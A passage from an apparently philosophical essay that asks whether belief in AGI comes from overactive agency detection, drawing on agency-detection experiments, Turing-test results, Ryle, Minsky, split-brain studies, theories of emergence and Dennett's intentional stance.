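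A bias in the belief itself would do harm. If an animal mistook a 0.2% probability of attack for 2%, it would run from a thousand rustles when only two were attacks. If each run does one unit of harm, the 998 unnecessary runs would do 998 units of harm, while avoiding the two attacks would prevent only 198.

A defender of Barrett could reply that evolution does not produce ideal calculators, and that perhaps an animal that cannot separate a small probability from a decision gets the right behaviour most easily by seeing a predator. But the argument that missing a predator is worse than a false alarm does not establish this. The difference between the two errors also makes the theory hard to test. Maij and colleagues point out that if missing an agent is worse than a false alarm, even a perfectly rational participant should say "agent" too often, so perhaps only a task in which both errors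 are equally bad can reveal a bias in perception.

The difference between caution and belief also matters for AI. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance that a machine is pursuing its own goals may reasonably take precautions. A critic who treats those precautions as a sign of an illusion mistakes a judgement about possible harm for a belief that the machine has such goals.

### Tests of over-detection

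If the device evolved as protection against predators, fear should make it more sensitive. Maij and colleagues tested this in six experiments with 233 participants. In most of the experiments, people looked for a human figure among moving points of light or listened for a voice in white noise. The researchers used threatening pictures, horror music or a virtual walk through a dark basement to frighten them.

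Fear did not increase false detections in any of the experiments. The basement was the most frightening condition, with average anxiety of 2.82, compared with 1.80 in the control scene, a desert. The 31 people in that experiment listened for voices while they explored each scene, and if anything they heard more in the desert.

A result worse for the theory is that, in every task that involved detecting a human, participants leaned towards answering that nobody was there. In the statistics the researchers used, this means that participants missed real agents at a higher rate than they reported imaginary ones. False detections were still common, at 26.1% of the trials without an agent across all the experiments, but these tasks gave no sign that human perception errs mainly towards seeing agents that are not there.

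The exception was the task with moving shapes, in which participants leaned towards seeing intention, though Maij and colleagues call the bias small. This task may be the more relevant one for chatbots, because a user is interpreting the behaviour of something in plain view, not searching for a hidden person.

The frightening material in these experiments had nothing to do with the figures or voices, which may be why it had no effect. Szymanek and colleagues tried to fix this. They sent 199 people through a foggy virtual forest for five minutes and asked them to press a button whenever they noticed one of the beings that supposedly lived there, though there were none. They told half the participants that the beings were hostile and the other half that they were neutral. The group expecting hostile beings pressed the button 4.89 times on average and the other group 3.08 times.

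The large difference partly reflects a few people who pressed very often (one of them 61 times), and the p-value was 0.060, just short of the usual standard of 0.05. But a further analysis could not rule out a meaningful effect, and two earlier sets of studies had reported that threat increases detection. The link between fear and detecting agents that aren't there remains unsettled, so any argument about AGI that depends on it relies on a mechanism psychologists have not confirmed.

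### Expectation

Participants given neutral instructions still reported about three beings each in an empty forest, although nobody had frightened them. They had a simple reason to report beings, since the researchers had told them that beings lived there.

This kind of expectation is central to Andersen's theory. On his account, the brain detects agents without a special device for it, by combining how likely an agent seemed beforehand with how well an agent would explain the sensory input. Suppose one walker starts out 50% sure that a dark shape is a being, and another only 5% sure. In thick fog, the shape might fit a being 1.5 times as well as a bush. The first walker's estimate then rises to 60% and the second's to about 7%, so both estimates still depend mostly on what the walkers expected. In good light, if the shape really is a being, it might fit a being 100 times as well as a bush,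 and the estimates would rise to 99% and 84%.

Andersen, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2019), in *Agency detection in predictive minds*, tested both parts of the idea in a virtual forest with no agents in it. People who expected more beings reported more of them, and so did people who had less reliable sensory information. These results make Barrett's specialised detector less necessary, but they do not quite refute his theory. Sasaki and Cohen (2019) replied that theories with a specialised detector also leave room for prior expectations, so evidence that expectations matter fits both views.

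Neil Van Leeuwen and Michiel van Elk, in *Seeking the supernatural* (2019), separate general religious beliefs, such as that God exists, from personal ones, such as that God appeared to me last night. They argue that people get general beliefs mostly from the surrounding culture. Agency detection matters later, when someone who already has the general idea has an experience that seems to confirm it. Shtulman, in *Do religious experiences shape religious beliefs or religious concepts?*, writes that agency detection in this model affects whether people go from learning about a religious idea to fully embracing it, but is not the source of the idea.

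If the model carries over to AI, it counts against a simple debunking of AGI. Agency detection could well explain a personal belief such as "A chatbot understood me last night." But most people get the general belief that machines will soon match the breadth of human ability from companies, newspapers and researchers, although a vivid conversation may make it feel more convincing. Whether that general belief is justified depends on what the companies and researchers based it on, which experiments in virtual forests cannot show.

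### What people attribute to chatbots

Whether people see a human in a machine also depends on their own needs. In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that people anthropomorphise more when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind and seems to apply, when they want to explain or predict something puzzling, and when they lack human company. Maij and colleagues cite experiments in which loneliness, uncertainty or a loss of control increased anthropomorphism.

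Chatbots can meet all three conditions. They produce language, which until recently only people did; their answers are hard to predict; and some users turn to them out of loneliness. The theory also implies that the same program should seem like an agent to some people and not to others. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, cite a 2024 study in which some participants described chatbots as agents after talking to them and others did not.

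Timaite and Castelle go further and argue that agency is always a status that observers grant in a social setting, never a property of an individual. This view helps the sceptic less than it seems to, because if agency exists only where people attribute it, nobody can be mistaken in detecting an agent, and the idea of a false alarm makes no sense. That problem doesn't affect Timaite and Castelle's own worry, which is that a company can shift blame for harm onto its model by persuading the public to see the model as an agent.

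In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, measured how easily people mistake a program for a human. Nearly 300 participants took part in rounds of a Turing test. In each round, a judge held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and then said which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the person in 73% of its rounds when it had instructions to play a particular human character, and in 36% when it didn't. They chose ELIZA in 23% of its rounds, slightly more than the 21% for GPT-4o, a far more capable model that also had no character to play.

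Judging which of two partners is human differs from deciding whether something is an agent, but the figures show that how human a program seems does not depend only on what it can do. GPT-4.5 succeeded twice as often when it played a character, though doing so taught it nothing, and a 1960s program that could not add two numbers did about as well as one that could write software.

In a 2025 experiment, Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming found a related separation in users' opinions. They asked 410 people to rate how far a language model had various mental states, then let them revise their answers to a task after seeing the model's advice. People who rated the model as more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more experience, such as emotions and consciousness, took it somewhat less often. If people believed in a machine's abilities because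 they sensed someone there, both ratings should have predicted taking more advice.

### The debunking argument at its strongest

The failure to confirm Barrett's device might seem to finish off the claim that belief in AGI is an illusion of agency detection. But a sceptic can drop the device, along with the predators and the evolution, and still have an argument:

1. Fluent language gives many people the impression of a mind, whether or not there is one.
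2. Developers train chatbots to produce fluent, humanlike language, so the impression would arise even if the machines had no general intelligence.
3. People assume that whatever seems to have a mind also has the broad abilities that come with a human mind.
4. Belief in AGI that rests on this impression is therefore unjustified.

Different critics support different parts of the argument. ELIZA is the classic evidence for the claim about fluent language. Rao comes closest to making the step from minds to abilities, arguing that people inflate traits they see in themselves and project them onto machines. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* adds that researchers are as prone to this as anyone else.

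Salvaggio makes the claim about training most directly, describing a language model as built "for the explicit task of deceiving functionalists", philosophers who hold that having a mind depends on what a system does. The point holds even if the engineers intend no deception. As with Tim Maudlin's fake fruit, the better the imitation, the less we can conclude from the resemblance, and training on human writing could produce a very good imitation of someone who understands.

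This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a chatbot understands. Whether it undermines belief in AGI depends on how much people base that belief on inferring broad abilities from the appearance of a mind, rather than on other grounds.

### From a mind to general ability

Detecting an agent does not normally involve attributing general intelligence to it. A hiker who mistakes a stump for a bear has detected an agent without supposing that it can do mathematics. Heider and Simmel's viewers treated both triangles as people but judged their intelligence differently. Of the 36 viewers in the second group, 13 called the small triangle clever or crafty, while three called the large one stupid. Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) list the capacities that psychologists include under agency detection, among them noticing self-propelled movement, the structure of a body, goal-directed behaviour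 and the traces that agents leave behind. None of these is a judgement about how many kinds of problem the agent can solve.

Language makes the step more tempting. ELIZA's users did credit it with knowledge and reasoning, because they needed to do so to make sense of its replies. With humans, it is usually safe to infer knowledge from fluent speech. Someone who can discuss contract law fluently for an hour has probably studied it and could probably advise a client. The same inference about a chatbot may be badly wrong, so the sceptic has a strong argument here.

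But if belief in AGI came mainly from an impression of mind, it should be strongest among people who feel that a chatbot is conscious or cares about them, and it should weaken when they learn how the program works. The results on advice suggest the opposite, at least for trust. A direct test would measure how readily people see agents in random movement and how broad they think a machine's abilities are. A strong correlation between the two, after controlling for what people knew about the machine's performance, would support the sceptic. Without such a result, agency detection is a possible but unestablished cause of belief in AGI.

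### Whether test scores depend on the impression

People also believe in AGI because of what machines do on tests. When a computer runs a program on test inputs and compares the output with the right answers, overactive agency detection can't affect the score. Salvaggio grants this for programming: "Code runs or doesn't run." Salvaggio adds that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell apart from one that can.

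Other tests are less well protected. A ranking based on which of two answers users prefer can reward a warm or confident style. Salvaggio argues more broadly that the reasoning is circular because developers use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it. This is a strong objection to tests of whether a judge finds the answers humanlike, because if training rewarded humanlike answers, a good score shows little more than that the training worked.

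The circularity objection is much weaker for tasks with checkable answers. A student who solves thousands of problems to prepare for a mathematics exam has trained for the test, but a good result on new problems is still evidence of mathematical ability. The circularity would be real if the student had seen the exam questions beforehand. That can happen with AI systems too, and the remedy is to write new questions, which works whether or not anyone sees an agent in the machine.

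Salvaggio's main examples are tasks where success is harder to define, such as consoling a lonely person. In Salvaggio's view, a program can supply the words but not the presence of another person, and a user who feels consoled is responding to a projection. This may be true of consolation, and it would limit what a machine can offer as a companion, but it would count against AGI only if the definition of AGI included companionship.

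Salvaggio accepts that a language model can pass the bar exam, but objects that current systems do not behave as though they know the law in ways that matter in practice, such as valuing truth. This objection is about behaviour, so it can be tested. An examiner could check how often a system cites precedents that do not exist, or whether its advice makes clear when a client's case is weak. If the system did badly, we should conclude that it lacks part of a lawyer's ability. That would be a reason to say that AGI has not arrived, and saying so assumes that we know what its arrival would involve.

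People can still project human traits onto a machine when they interpret its test score. Examiners can license lawyers based on a written exam because people who pass it tend to have other abilities that it doesn't test. Someone who interprets a machine's score the same way assumes that its abilities go together as a person's do, and the score doesn't support that assumption. So the sceptic is right to object when people infer general intelligence from a few impressive results, but the objection weakens as testers measure more of the abilities directly.

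### The opposite error

Sceptics usually discuss only the mistake of seeing a mind where there is none, but missing one that is there may be as common. The participants who listened for voices and looked for walking figures tended to make the second mistake, even in frightening conditions.

Judges in Jones and Bergen's Turing test also mistook people for machines after talking to them for five minutes. A judge who picked the program as the human was also taking the real person for a machine, and this happened in 73% of the rounds against GPT-4.5 in character and 23% of the rounds against ELIZA. Because the design ties the two errors together, it cannot show which one people are more prone to.

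The rule about losses can also raise the threshold for treating something as an agent. Suppose a scientist would lose their reputation if a chatbot fooled them, but almost nothing if they dismissed a machine that deserved to be taken seriously. If the first loss is 99 times as large as the second, the threshold for publicly treating the machine as an agent is a 99% probability that it is one. A scientist who thought the probability was 95% would stay silent, and others might mistake the silence for disbelief.

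Weizenbaum described another source of the error at the start of his paper on ELIZA. He wrote that once a program's workings are explained, "its magic crumbles away" and it looks like a mere collection of procedures. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. This was the right response to ELIZA, but every computer program is a collection of procedures, and a machine with abilities as broad as a human's would be one too. An observer could think "it is only carrying out procedures" whether or not a machine was generally intelligent, so by the standard that sceptics apply to the feeling of talking to a mind, that thought is no evidence against AGI.

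## From 1949: Minds without a central agent, and agents as useful approximations

David Hume wrote in 1739 that he looked inward and found only a bundle of perceptions, never a self that had them. His account challenges people who dismiss a computer program as a mere collection of procedures, because they assume a mind is more than that. Many later philosophers and AI researchers have agreed with Hume. Sceptics about AGI build on their work, arguing that if there is no agent even inside a human head, the idea of an artificial one rests on a mistake about ourselves.

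### The university and the tower of blocks

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the view, which goes back to Descartes, that a mind is a separate thing that lives in the body and steers it. Ryle called this "the Ghost in the Machine" and, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, blamed it on a "category mistake". Language Humanities' *What Is a Category Mistake?* retells his best-known example. A visitor to Oxford sees its colleges, departments and libraries, then asks where the university is. The visitor expects another building, but the university is the way those places and people work together. Ryle thought anyone who looks for a mind behind intelligent behaviour makes the same mistake.

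The visitor would also be wrong to conclude that Oxford has no university. Ryle's example counts against a ghost in the machine, but it gives no reason to deny that people have minds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* notes that many readers have taken Ryle to be replacing the ghost with behaviourism, the view that talk about minds is really talk about behaviour. This view leaves open how a body without a ghost can behave intelligently.

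Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, tried to answer that question in *The Society of Mind* (1986). An early section, *The World of Blocks*, describes a child building a tower. A process called Builder is in charge, but it can only switch on other processes. Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts on another block, and End stops the work when the tower is tall enough. Add in turn depends on Find, Get and Put, which depend on still simpler processes for seeing, grasping and moving the hand. Builder seems to know how to build towers when watched from outside, but someone who looked inside would find only "a few switches" that turn one another on and off.

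Minsky insisted that none of the parts could be intelligent, because otherwise his theory would be like the nineteenth-century chess machine that had a person hidden inside. Whenever a part seems to need intelligence, the theorist has to replace it with simpler parts. Find is a hard case because it must avoid choosing a block that is holding up the tower, and Minsky admitted that this requires some understanding of the scene. His account of Builder is therefore more a plan for an explanation than a finished one. Still, in the late 1960s his laboratory had built a robot that copied block structures with a camera and a mechanical hand, using hundreds of little programs, so the plan had worked for at least one task.

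Minsky confusingly called the simple processes "agents", although assuming that a switch has goals doesn't help anyone predict it. He called a group of them viewed from outside an "agency", and wrote that as an agency Builder "seems to know its job". He compared this to a steering wheel, which a driver uses to turn the car and a mechanic sees as one link in a chain of shafts and gears. Both descriptions are true and suit different purposes.

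Minsky treated intelligence as real. *The Society of the Mind* (Durusau, 2013) quotes the prologue of Minsky's book, where he writes that joining mindless processes in certain special ways "leads to true intelligence".

### A part that makes up reasons

Even if many processes produce our actions, it feels as though one of them, the conscious self, knows why we act and decides what we do. Experiments on people with split brains cast doubt on this. Surgeons had treated these patients' epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, each half receives visual information only from the opposite side of the visual field and controls only the opposite hand, and in most patients only the left half can produce speech.

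In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes the best-known experiment. He and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient's left hemisphere a bird's foot and the right hemisphere a snow scene, then asked the patient to point to related pictures. The right hand chose a chicken and the left hand chose a shovel. When they asked why, the left hemisphere had to explain both choices, although it had not seen the snow. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* reports that the reply began "Oh, that's simple" and explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

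*A little history goes a long way* describes another test, in which researchers flashed the words "stand up" to a patient's right hemisphere. The patient stood up, and when they asked why, the left hemisphere said "Oh, I needed to stretch." Gazzaniga calls the process that invents such reasons the interpreter.

He thinks the interpreter looks for order even where there is none. When a light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time, in random order, people try to work out the sequence and guess correctly only 68% of the time. Someone who guessed "top" on a random 80% of trials would get the same score on average, since (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68. Rats and the right hemisphere of a split-brain patient tend to guess "top" every time, which is correct 80% of the time.

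These findings come from a small number of patients. *Split-Brain* points out that surgeons did not cut the same connections in all of them, and that researchers still disagree about how many conscious minds such a patient has. According to *Hemispheric disparity theory*, the patients' experience appears largely unified.

The experiments show that a sincere and fluent explanation can come from a process that had no part in the decision, but they don't show that people always make up their reasons. The left hemisphere was guessing because the operation had cut it off from the true explanation, which an intact brain may often have access to.

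A sceptic can fairly cite this against the idea that one central agent controls the mind, but both choices made sense. Anyone who knew what the right hemisphere had seen could have predicted that it would choose the shovel. The hemisphere that couldn't speak was therefore acting purposefully, even though the one that gave the reasons did not control it.

### Weak and strong emergence

Builder's skill is an example of emergence, a word that philosophers use for two very different claims.

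Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from the truths about its parts. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. If he is right, nature must have laws, beyond those of physics, that connect brains to experience.

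Weak emergence is less mysterious. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a property of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, including the starting state, but only by simulating the system step by step. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and complains that its defenders keep citing the same few papers, then about 25 years old. Chalmers defines weak emergence more loosely, to include any high-level fact that the rules for the parts would not lead us to expect.

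The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life provides both of them with examples. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. At every tick, each cell counts how many of its eight neighbours are on:

- If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next tick.
- Otherwise, the cell is off at the next tick.

One starting pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, spreads across the grid for a long time, throwing off debris. Bedau asked whether it grows forever and knew of no way to find out except to run the rule. It settles down after 1,103 ticks. Everything it does follows from the rule, so nothing about it is strongly emergent, but the fact that it settles down appears to be weakly emergent.

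Minsky's account of Builder needs only the weak kind. So does the claim that a machine made of simple parts could be an agent, in the sense of a system whose goals help to predict its behaviour. A sceptic who uses "agent" to mean a conscious subject is raising a different question, and Chalmers would say that facts about the parts do not settle it.

### Whether "emergence" explains anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, attacked the word "emergence" in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007). He had lost count of how often people told him that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon, as if that explained it. He wrote that after hearing this, "You can make no new predictions." Everything larger than a quark arises from the interaction of smaller things, he argued, so the word rules nothing out. He compared its popularity to that of "magic" in earlier times. He accepted the verb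 "emerges" when people say that chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms, because physicists have a detailed model of those interactions that others can check.

*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* objects that calling consciousness emergent conveys more than calling it a phenomenon. But it defines emergence as a whole having properties that its smaller parts lack, and in that sense the word adds little. Chalmers observes that filing cabinets and decks of cards have emergent properties by that definition. *Is Emergence Magic?* makes the better complaint that Yudkowsky criticised loose popular uses of the word and ignored its leading defenders.

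Under Bedau's definition, anyone can refute a claim that a property is weakly emergent by finding a shortcut to it. For example, the glider, another five-cell pattern in the Game of Life, returns to its original shape every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. We can tell without running 4,000 ticks that it will have moved 1,000 cells by then. A lone glider's position is therefore not weakly emergent by Bedau's definition, although Chalmers, who asks only whether a pattern is unexpected, counts gliders as a clear example of weak emergence.

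Bedau concedes that people can seldom prove there is no shortcut, and relies on nobody having found one. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, argues that the difference between processes with and without shortcuts is still objective, because it doesn't depend on how clever we are.

Research on emergent patterns can also produce new predictions. Bedau describes a simulation by the physicist Norman Packard in which simple creatures wander over a grid looking for food. Their genes determine how they move and, in a later version, how often they mutate. The program has no rule for adjusting mutation rates to the creatures' needs. But too many mutations destroy good strategies and too few prevent new ones, so Bedau expected natural selection to push the rate towards a middle range, between about one in a thousand and one in a hundred, and it did. He also expected the rate to rise if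 the creatures suddenly needed new strategies. When the researchers scrambled every creature's movement genes, the average mutation rate rose sharply and later fell back.

Yudkowsky is right about the sentence he was attacking. Telling an engineer that intelligence is weakly emergent suggests that they will have to build systems and watch them, but not which systems to build. But the reply to the sceptic only needs wholes to have properties that their parts lack, and doesn't use emergence to explain intelligence. Yudkowsky should accept that much, since his complaint is that nearly all wholes have such properties.

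### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a positive reason to believe in agents, which is that we predict many things far better by treating them as agents. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move.

- From the physical stance, you use the laws of nature and the exact state of the hardware, and follow each electrical signal through the circuits until a move comes out.
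- From the design stance, you assume that the hardware works as its makers intended, and you work through the instructions in the program.
- From the intentional stance, you assume that the computer knows the position and wants to win, and you ask what the best move would be.

Suppose you are playing chess against a computer and leave your queen undefended where a pawn can take it. Predicting the reply from the physical stance could mean tracing billions of signals, and predicting it from the design stance could mean checking every position the program evaluates. From the intentional stance, you can see in a second that the computer will take the queen.

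The quicker methods can fail in more ways. A prediction from the design stance fails if the hardware breaks, and one from the intentional stance also fails if the program plays badly. If someone has spilled water into the machine, only the physical stance helps. Dennett estimated that even when everything works, the intentional stance usually rules out only about 90% of the legal moves. In a position with 30 legal moves, that leaves three, which improves a guesser's chances from one in 30 to one in three.

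Dennett at first avoided the question of whether the computer really has beliefs, since the predictions are the same whatever we call its information. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, goes further and argues that anything this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He contrasts the strategy with astrology, which also gives people a rich set of descriptions to apply to one another, but whose predictions succeed only by luck or by being vague.

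The same standard, whether treating a system as an agent helps predict what it does, separates agents from things that only seem to be agents. A user with a strong impression that Weizenbaum's program ELIZA was an attentive therapist would expect it to notice when a story contradicted itself or a joke was cruel. These predictions would fail, while someone who had read the script could predict each reply almost word for word.

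### Bar codes and noise

A sceptic may answer that successful predictions show only that talk of beliefs and goals is convenient. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to explain when a convenient description also describes something real, starting with a much simpler case than a mind.

He printed several frames of 900 dots each, in ten rows of 90. Each row alternated ten black dots with ten white dots, starting and ending with black, so the rows together formed five black squares. He called this pattern bar code. The printing program then changed some of the dots at random, and he varied the number changed from frame to frame.

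A sender can always send a frame as 900 bits, one for each dot. If the frame has a pattern, a shorter message can describe the pattern, here bar code, and list the dots that break it. In Dennett's view, a pattern is real if such a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

Suppose that each dot has a 10% chance of being the wrong colour, so that a typical frame has 90 exceptions. Giving each exception's position would take ten bits, or 900 bits in total, which saves nothing. But a better code uses short labels for common events and long labels for rare ones. The best possible label for an event with probability p has an average length of log₂(1/p) bits, so

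- each of the 90 wrong dots costs log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.32 bits, which makes 299 bits;
- each of the 810 right dots costs log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.152 bits, which makes 123 bits.

The total is 422 bits. Without the pattern, the frame would need 900.

| Wrong dots | Bits needed beyond the pattern itself | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

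At 50%, the pattern is no help. Dennett included such a frame, made by the same program as the others, and no one could have told it from random dots. He decided that "indiscernible pattern" is close to a contradiction, though he was tempted to say that the pattern was still there but impossible to detect.

The message also has to describe bar code itself. If that takes 100 bits, the saving in a 900-dot frame disappears once about 31% of the dots are wrong. In a 9,000-dot frame, it disappears at about 44%. Faint patterns need more data, and the same should be true of agents. A few moves by a clumsy chess player may look random, but a hundred games would make it obvious that the player was trying to win.

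A process can also produce a pattern with sharp edges even if none of its steps specifies them. Dennett made another set of frames without the rule of ten black and ten white. He scattered black dots so that they were densest around five evenly spaced columns and thinned out gradually between them. He then repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical line at random and changed the odd one out to match the other two, and fairly crisp bars appeared.

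Dennett uses these frames to answer the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought beliefs could be real only if the brain contained matching structures, rather like sentences in an inner language. Dennett thinks beliefs could instead be like the second set of bars, a regularity that many small processes produce together. If so, a person could believe that it is raining even if a search of their brain found nothing that corresponded to that belief.

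### A chess player made of cells

Dennett went back to the Game of Life to get from bar codes to agents. Its rule predicts every cell perfectly, so there is no noise from the physical stance. But people who play with it soon start to talk about gliders that travel and "eaters" that destroy them. The cells themselves don't move and only turn on or off. A glider is a pattern that reappears one cell further along. Treating it as a moving object saves a great deal of calculation but leads to occasional errors, because stray debris can break a glider.

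Conway proved that patterns like these can form a computer that can run any program, including one that plays chess. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing version would need about ten trillion cells. If each cell were one millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across.

Someone who didn't know what this huge pattern was would probably make nothing of it, though they could still predict it by applying the rule to trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who realised that it was playing chess against itself could work out White's best move, and then which stream of gliders would represent that move. This prediction would sometimes be wrong, but it would take only minutes. Every cell follows the same rule, which contains no goal, but someone who didn't treat the whole pattern as a chess player would miss the most useful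 fact about it.

Dennett's claim that prediction can be easy is compatible with Bedau's view that there are no shortcuts to deriving weakly emergent properties, because Bedau means exact derivations and Dennett accepts some errors. Perhaps nobody can derive the chess player's next move from the rule without running the pattern, but someone who knows chess can make a good guess.

The general argument is that a high-level concept is useful when it lets people make predictions with less effort and tolerable errors, and keeps doing so in new cases. It doesn't need precise boundaries. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", made this point in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), writing that concepts like belief "are meaningful only in approximate theories". He thought critics unfairly destroy such concepts by demanding a definition that works in every conceivable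 situation.

If AGI is to benefit from the same argument, it has to make predictions of its own. Calling a system generally intelligent should lead us to expect that it will do well on kinds of task that nobody has yet tried it on, and we should be able to find out whether it does. A successful prediction that a system will pursue goals would show that it is an agent, which is a separate matter. (Some defenders of AGI make a more modest claim and treat the term as naming a direction of progress.)

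### Thermostats

The most common objection to Dennett is that his standard counts so many things as agents that calling a machine one means little. He says the intentional stance works on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough. He also applies it to clams, to apple trees that are "cautious" about deciding that spring has come, and to lightning, which an electrician told him always "wants" the best way to the ground.

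The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a remedy in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different signals, and no single chemical mechanism covers all of that behaviour and nothing else. The animal's desire for food unites the behaviour. In a simple thermostat, one mechanism, such as a metal strip that bends as it cools, explains everything the device does, so mentioning a desire for warmth adds nothing to the explanation.

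Dennett's test of shorter descriptions supports Bennett. "It wants the room at 20 degrees" is no shorter than "the switch closes below 20 degrees", and both lead to the same predictions. For the chess computer, the intentional description is far shorter than any alternative. How much the intentional stance saves over the next best description is a matter of degree. It saves almost nothing for a thermostat, a good deal for a mouse, and a huge amount for a person. This makes "agent" a vague word but still a usable one, like "heap".

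### The observer's part

A pattern that depends on someone's stance can also seem subjective. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything we do from physics alone. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett's version, in which they look at Wall Street and see only "vast congeries of subatomic particles". They would not need to believe in brokers, so perhaps we believe in brokers only because we can't predict what people do from physics alone.

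Dennett replied with a prediction contest, described in Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2*. A Martian and a human both predict that someone who has got out of a car to buy a bottle will get back in with it. The Martian needs an immense calculation to do this, while the human needs hardly any information. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian who didn't know about beliefs and desires, because the Martian would have missed the regularity that the human relied on, which was there all along.

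This reply rebuts the claim that observers invent the patterns. Dennett's frames support the reply, since rewriting the dots of a noisy bar code as a string of letters and digits would hide the pattern from us but not remove it. However, observers do choose which patterns to use, and Dennett accepts a surprising consequence of that.

Suppose Brown and Jones each have their own account of what a woman named Ella believes and wants, and each makes 100 yes-or-no predictions about her. They agree on 90 predictions, of which 85 are right. They disagree on the other ten, which may include something as serious as whether she will kill herself, and each is right on five, so both score 90%. Dennett says that if nothing about those ten cases would help either of them improve, no deeper fact makes one of them right about Ella's real beliefs.

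So a sceptic can say that there is sometimes no fact about exactly which goals a system has, but it doesn't follow that there are no facts about its goals. Brown and Jones agree about Ella 90% of the time, and a third person who thought she was trying to starve would lose nearly every bet.

### Eliminative materialism

Eliminative materialists think that beliefs and desires do not exist, and that we will stop talking about them once neuroscience gives us something better. The best known of them, Paul Churchland, argued in 1981 that our everyday psychology has hardly advanced since the ancient Greeks and explains little about sleep, memory or mental illness. He expected us to abandon it, as we have other failed theories. Shannon Vallor makes the same kind of argument when she compares general intelligence to phlogiston.

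Churchland called everyday psychology a "marvellous intellectual achievement" for predicting behaviour. But he thought that a person's words give only a flattened picture of the brain's complicated state, as a shadow does of a solid object, and that science would replace that picture.

Dennett agreed about the flattening but disagreed about the replacement. A complete account of the brain would certainly predict some behaviour we now treat as noise. But if using that account meant tracking billions of neurons, it would be like sending all 900 dots, and people would keep the quicker method for the same reason engineers still use Newton's mechanics. To eliminate beliefs, neuroscientists would have to find a description that is both better and simple enough to use. Dennett thought this was possible but offered to bet against it.

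His argument is about usefulness, and useful theories have been wrong before. Ancient astronomers predicted the positions of the planets quite well by supposing that each one rode on a small circle whose centre moved around a larger one. The planets do appear to move in a regular way, but the circles that were supposed to explain this don't exist. The success of the intentional stance likewise supports belief in a regularity in behaviour, but not in a commander in the head, a store of sentences, or any other particular machinery. If AGI is a useful approximation, that too supports only belief in a regularity in behaviour.

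### Whether "made of non-agents" means "not an agent"

A litre of air contains about 25 billion trillion molecules. Each molecule has a speed and a mass, but temperature belongs to the gas as a whole and depends on the average energy of the molecules' movement. It is still a real physical property. Without tracking any molecules, we can predict that heating a sealed can of air from 27 °C to 87 °C (300 to 360 degrees above absolute zero) will raise its pressure by a fifth.

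The inference "no part of this has temperature, so the whole has none" is therefore invalid, and so is the same inference about agents. It is valid for some properties, such as mass. If no part of a wall had mass, the wall would have none either. But being an agent in Dennett's sense depends on what the whole system does. A language model consists of multiplications and additions, none of which is an agent, but that doesn't show that the model as a whole isn't one.

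Eighteenth-century chemists thought heat was an invisible fluid, which they called caloric. When physicists explained heat as the movement of molecules, they gave up caloric because no such extra substance existed. They kept temperature because people could measure and use it, and the new theory explained why it worked. Ryle's ghost is like caloric, while agents in Dennett's sense are like temperature.

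Physicists can calculate temperature from the movement of molecules, but there is no accepted formula for calculating agency from circuits or neurons. However, people used thermometers for well over a century before physicists worked out how temperature relates to molecular movement. Until such a link is found, the important question is whether different ways of measuring agree, and researchers have begun to propose formal tests of agency that could show whether they do.

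The comparison also suggests what a sceptic could look for. A gas has a single temperature only when its molecules have had time to share out their energy. During an explosion, different parts of the gas are at very different temperatures, and a single number for the whole would give bad predictions. A system could fail to be a single agent in much the same way if its parts pursued separate goals and did not share information.

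Gazzaniga's team found a case of this. They flashed "bow" to one hemisphere of a split-brain patient and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow. It looked as though a single mind had combined the two words. Then they tried "sky" and "scraper". A single mind would have drawn a tall building, but the patient drew a sky above a scraper, because each hemisphere had drawn its own word in turn. The right hemisphere could combine two words when it saw both. After seeing "fire" and "arm", it drew a rifle. The researchers had known from the start that the brain has two halves made of cells, but they gave up the idea that one agent was doing the drawing only when it led them to expect a skyscraper and the patient drew something else.

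## From 1981: Whether intelligence research assumes the general factor it reports

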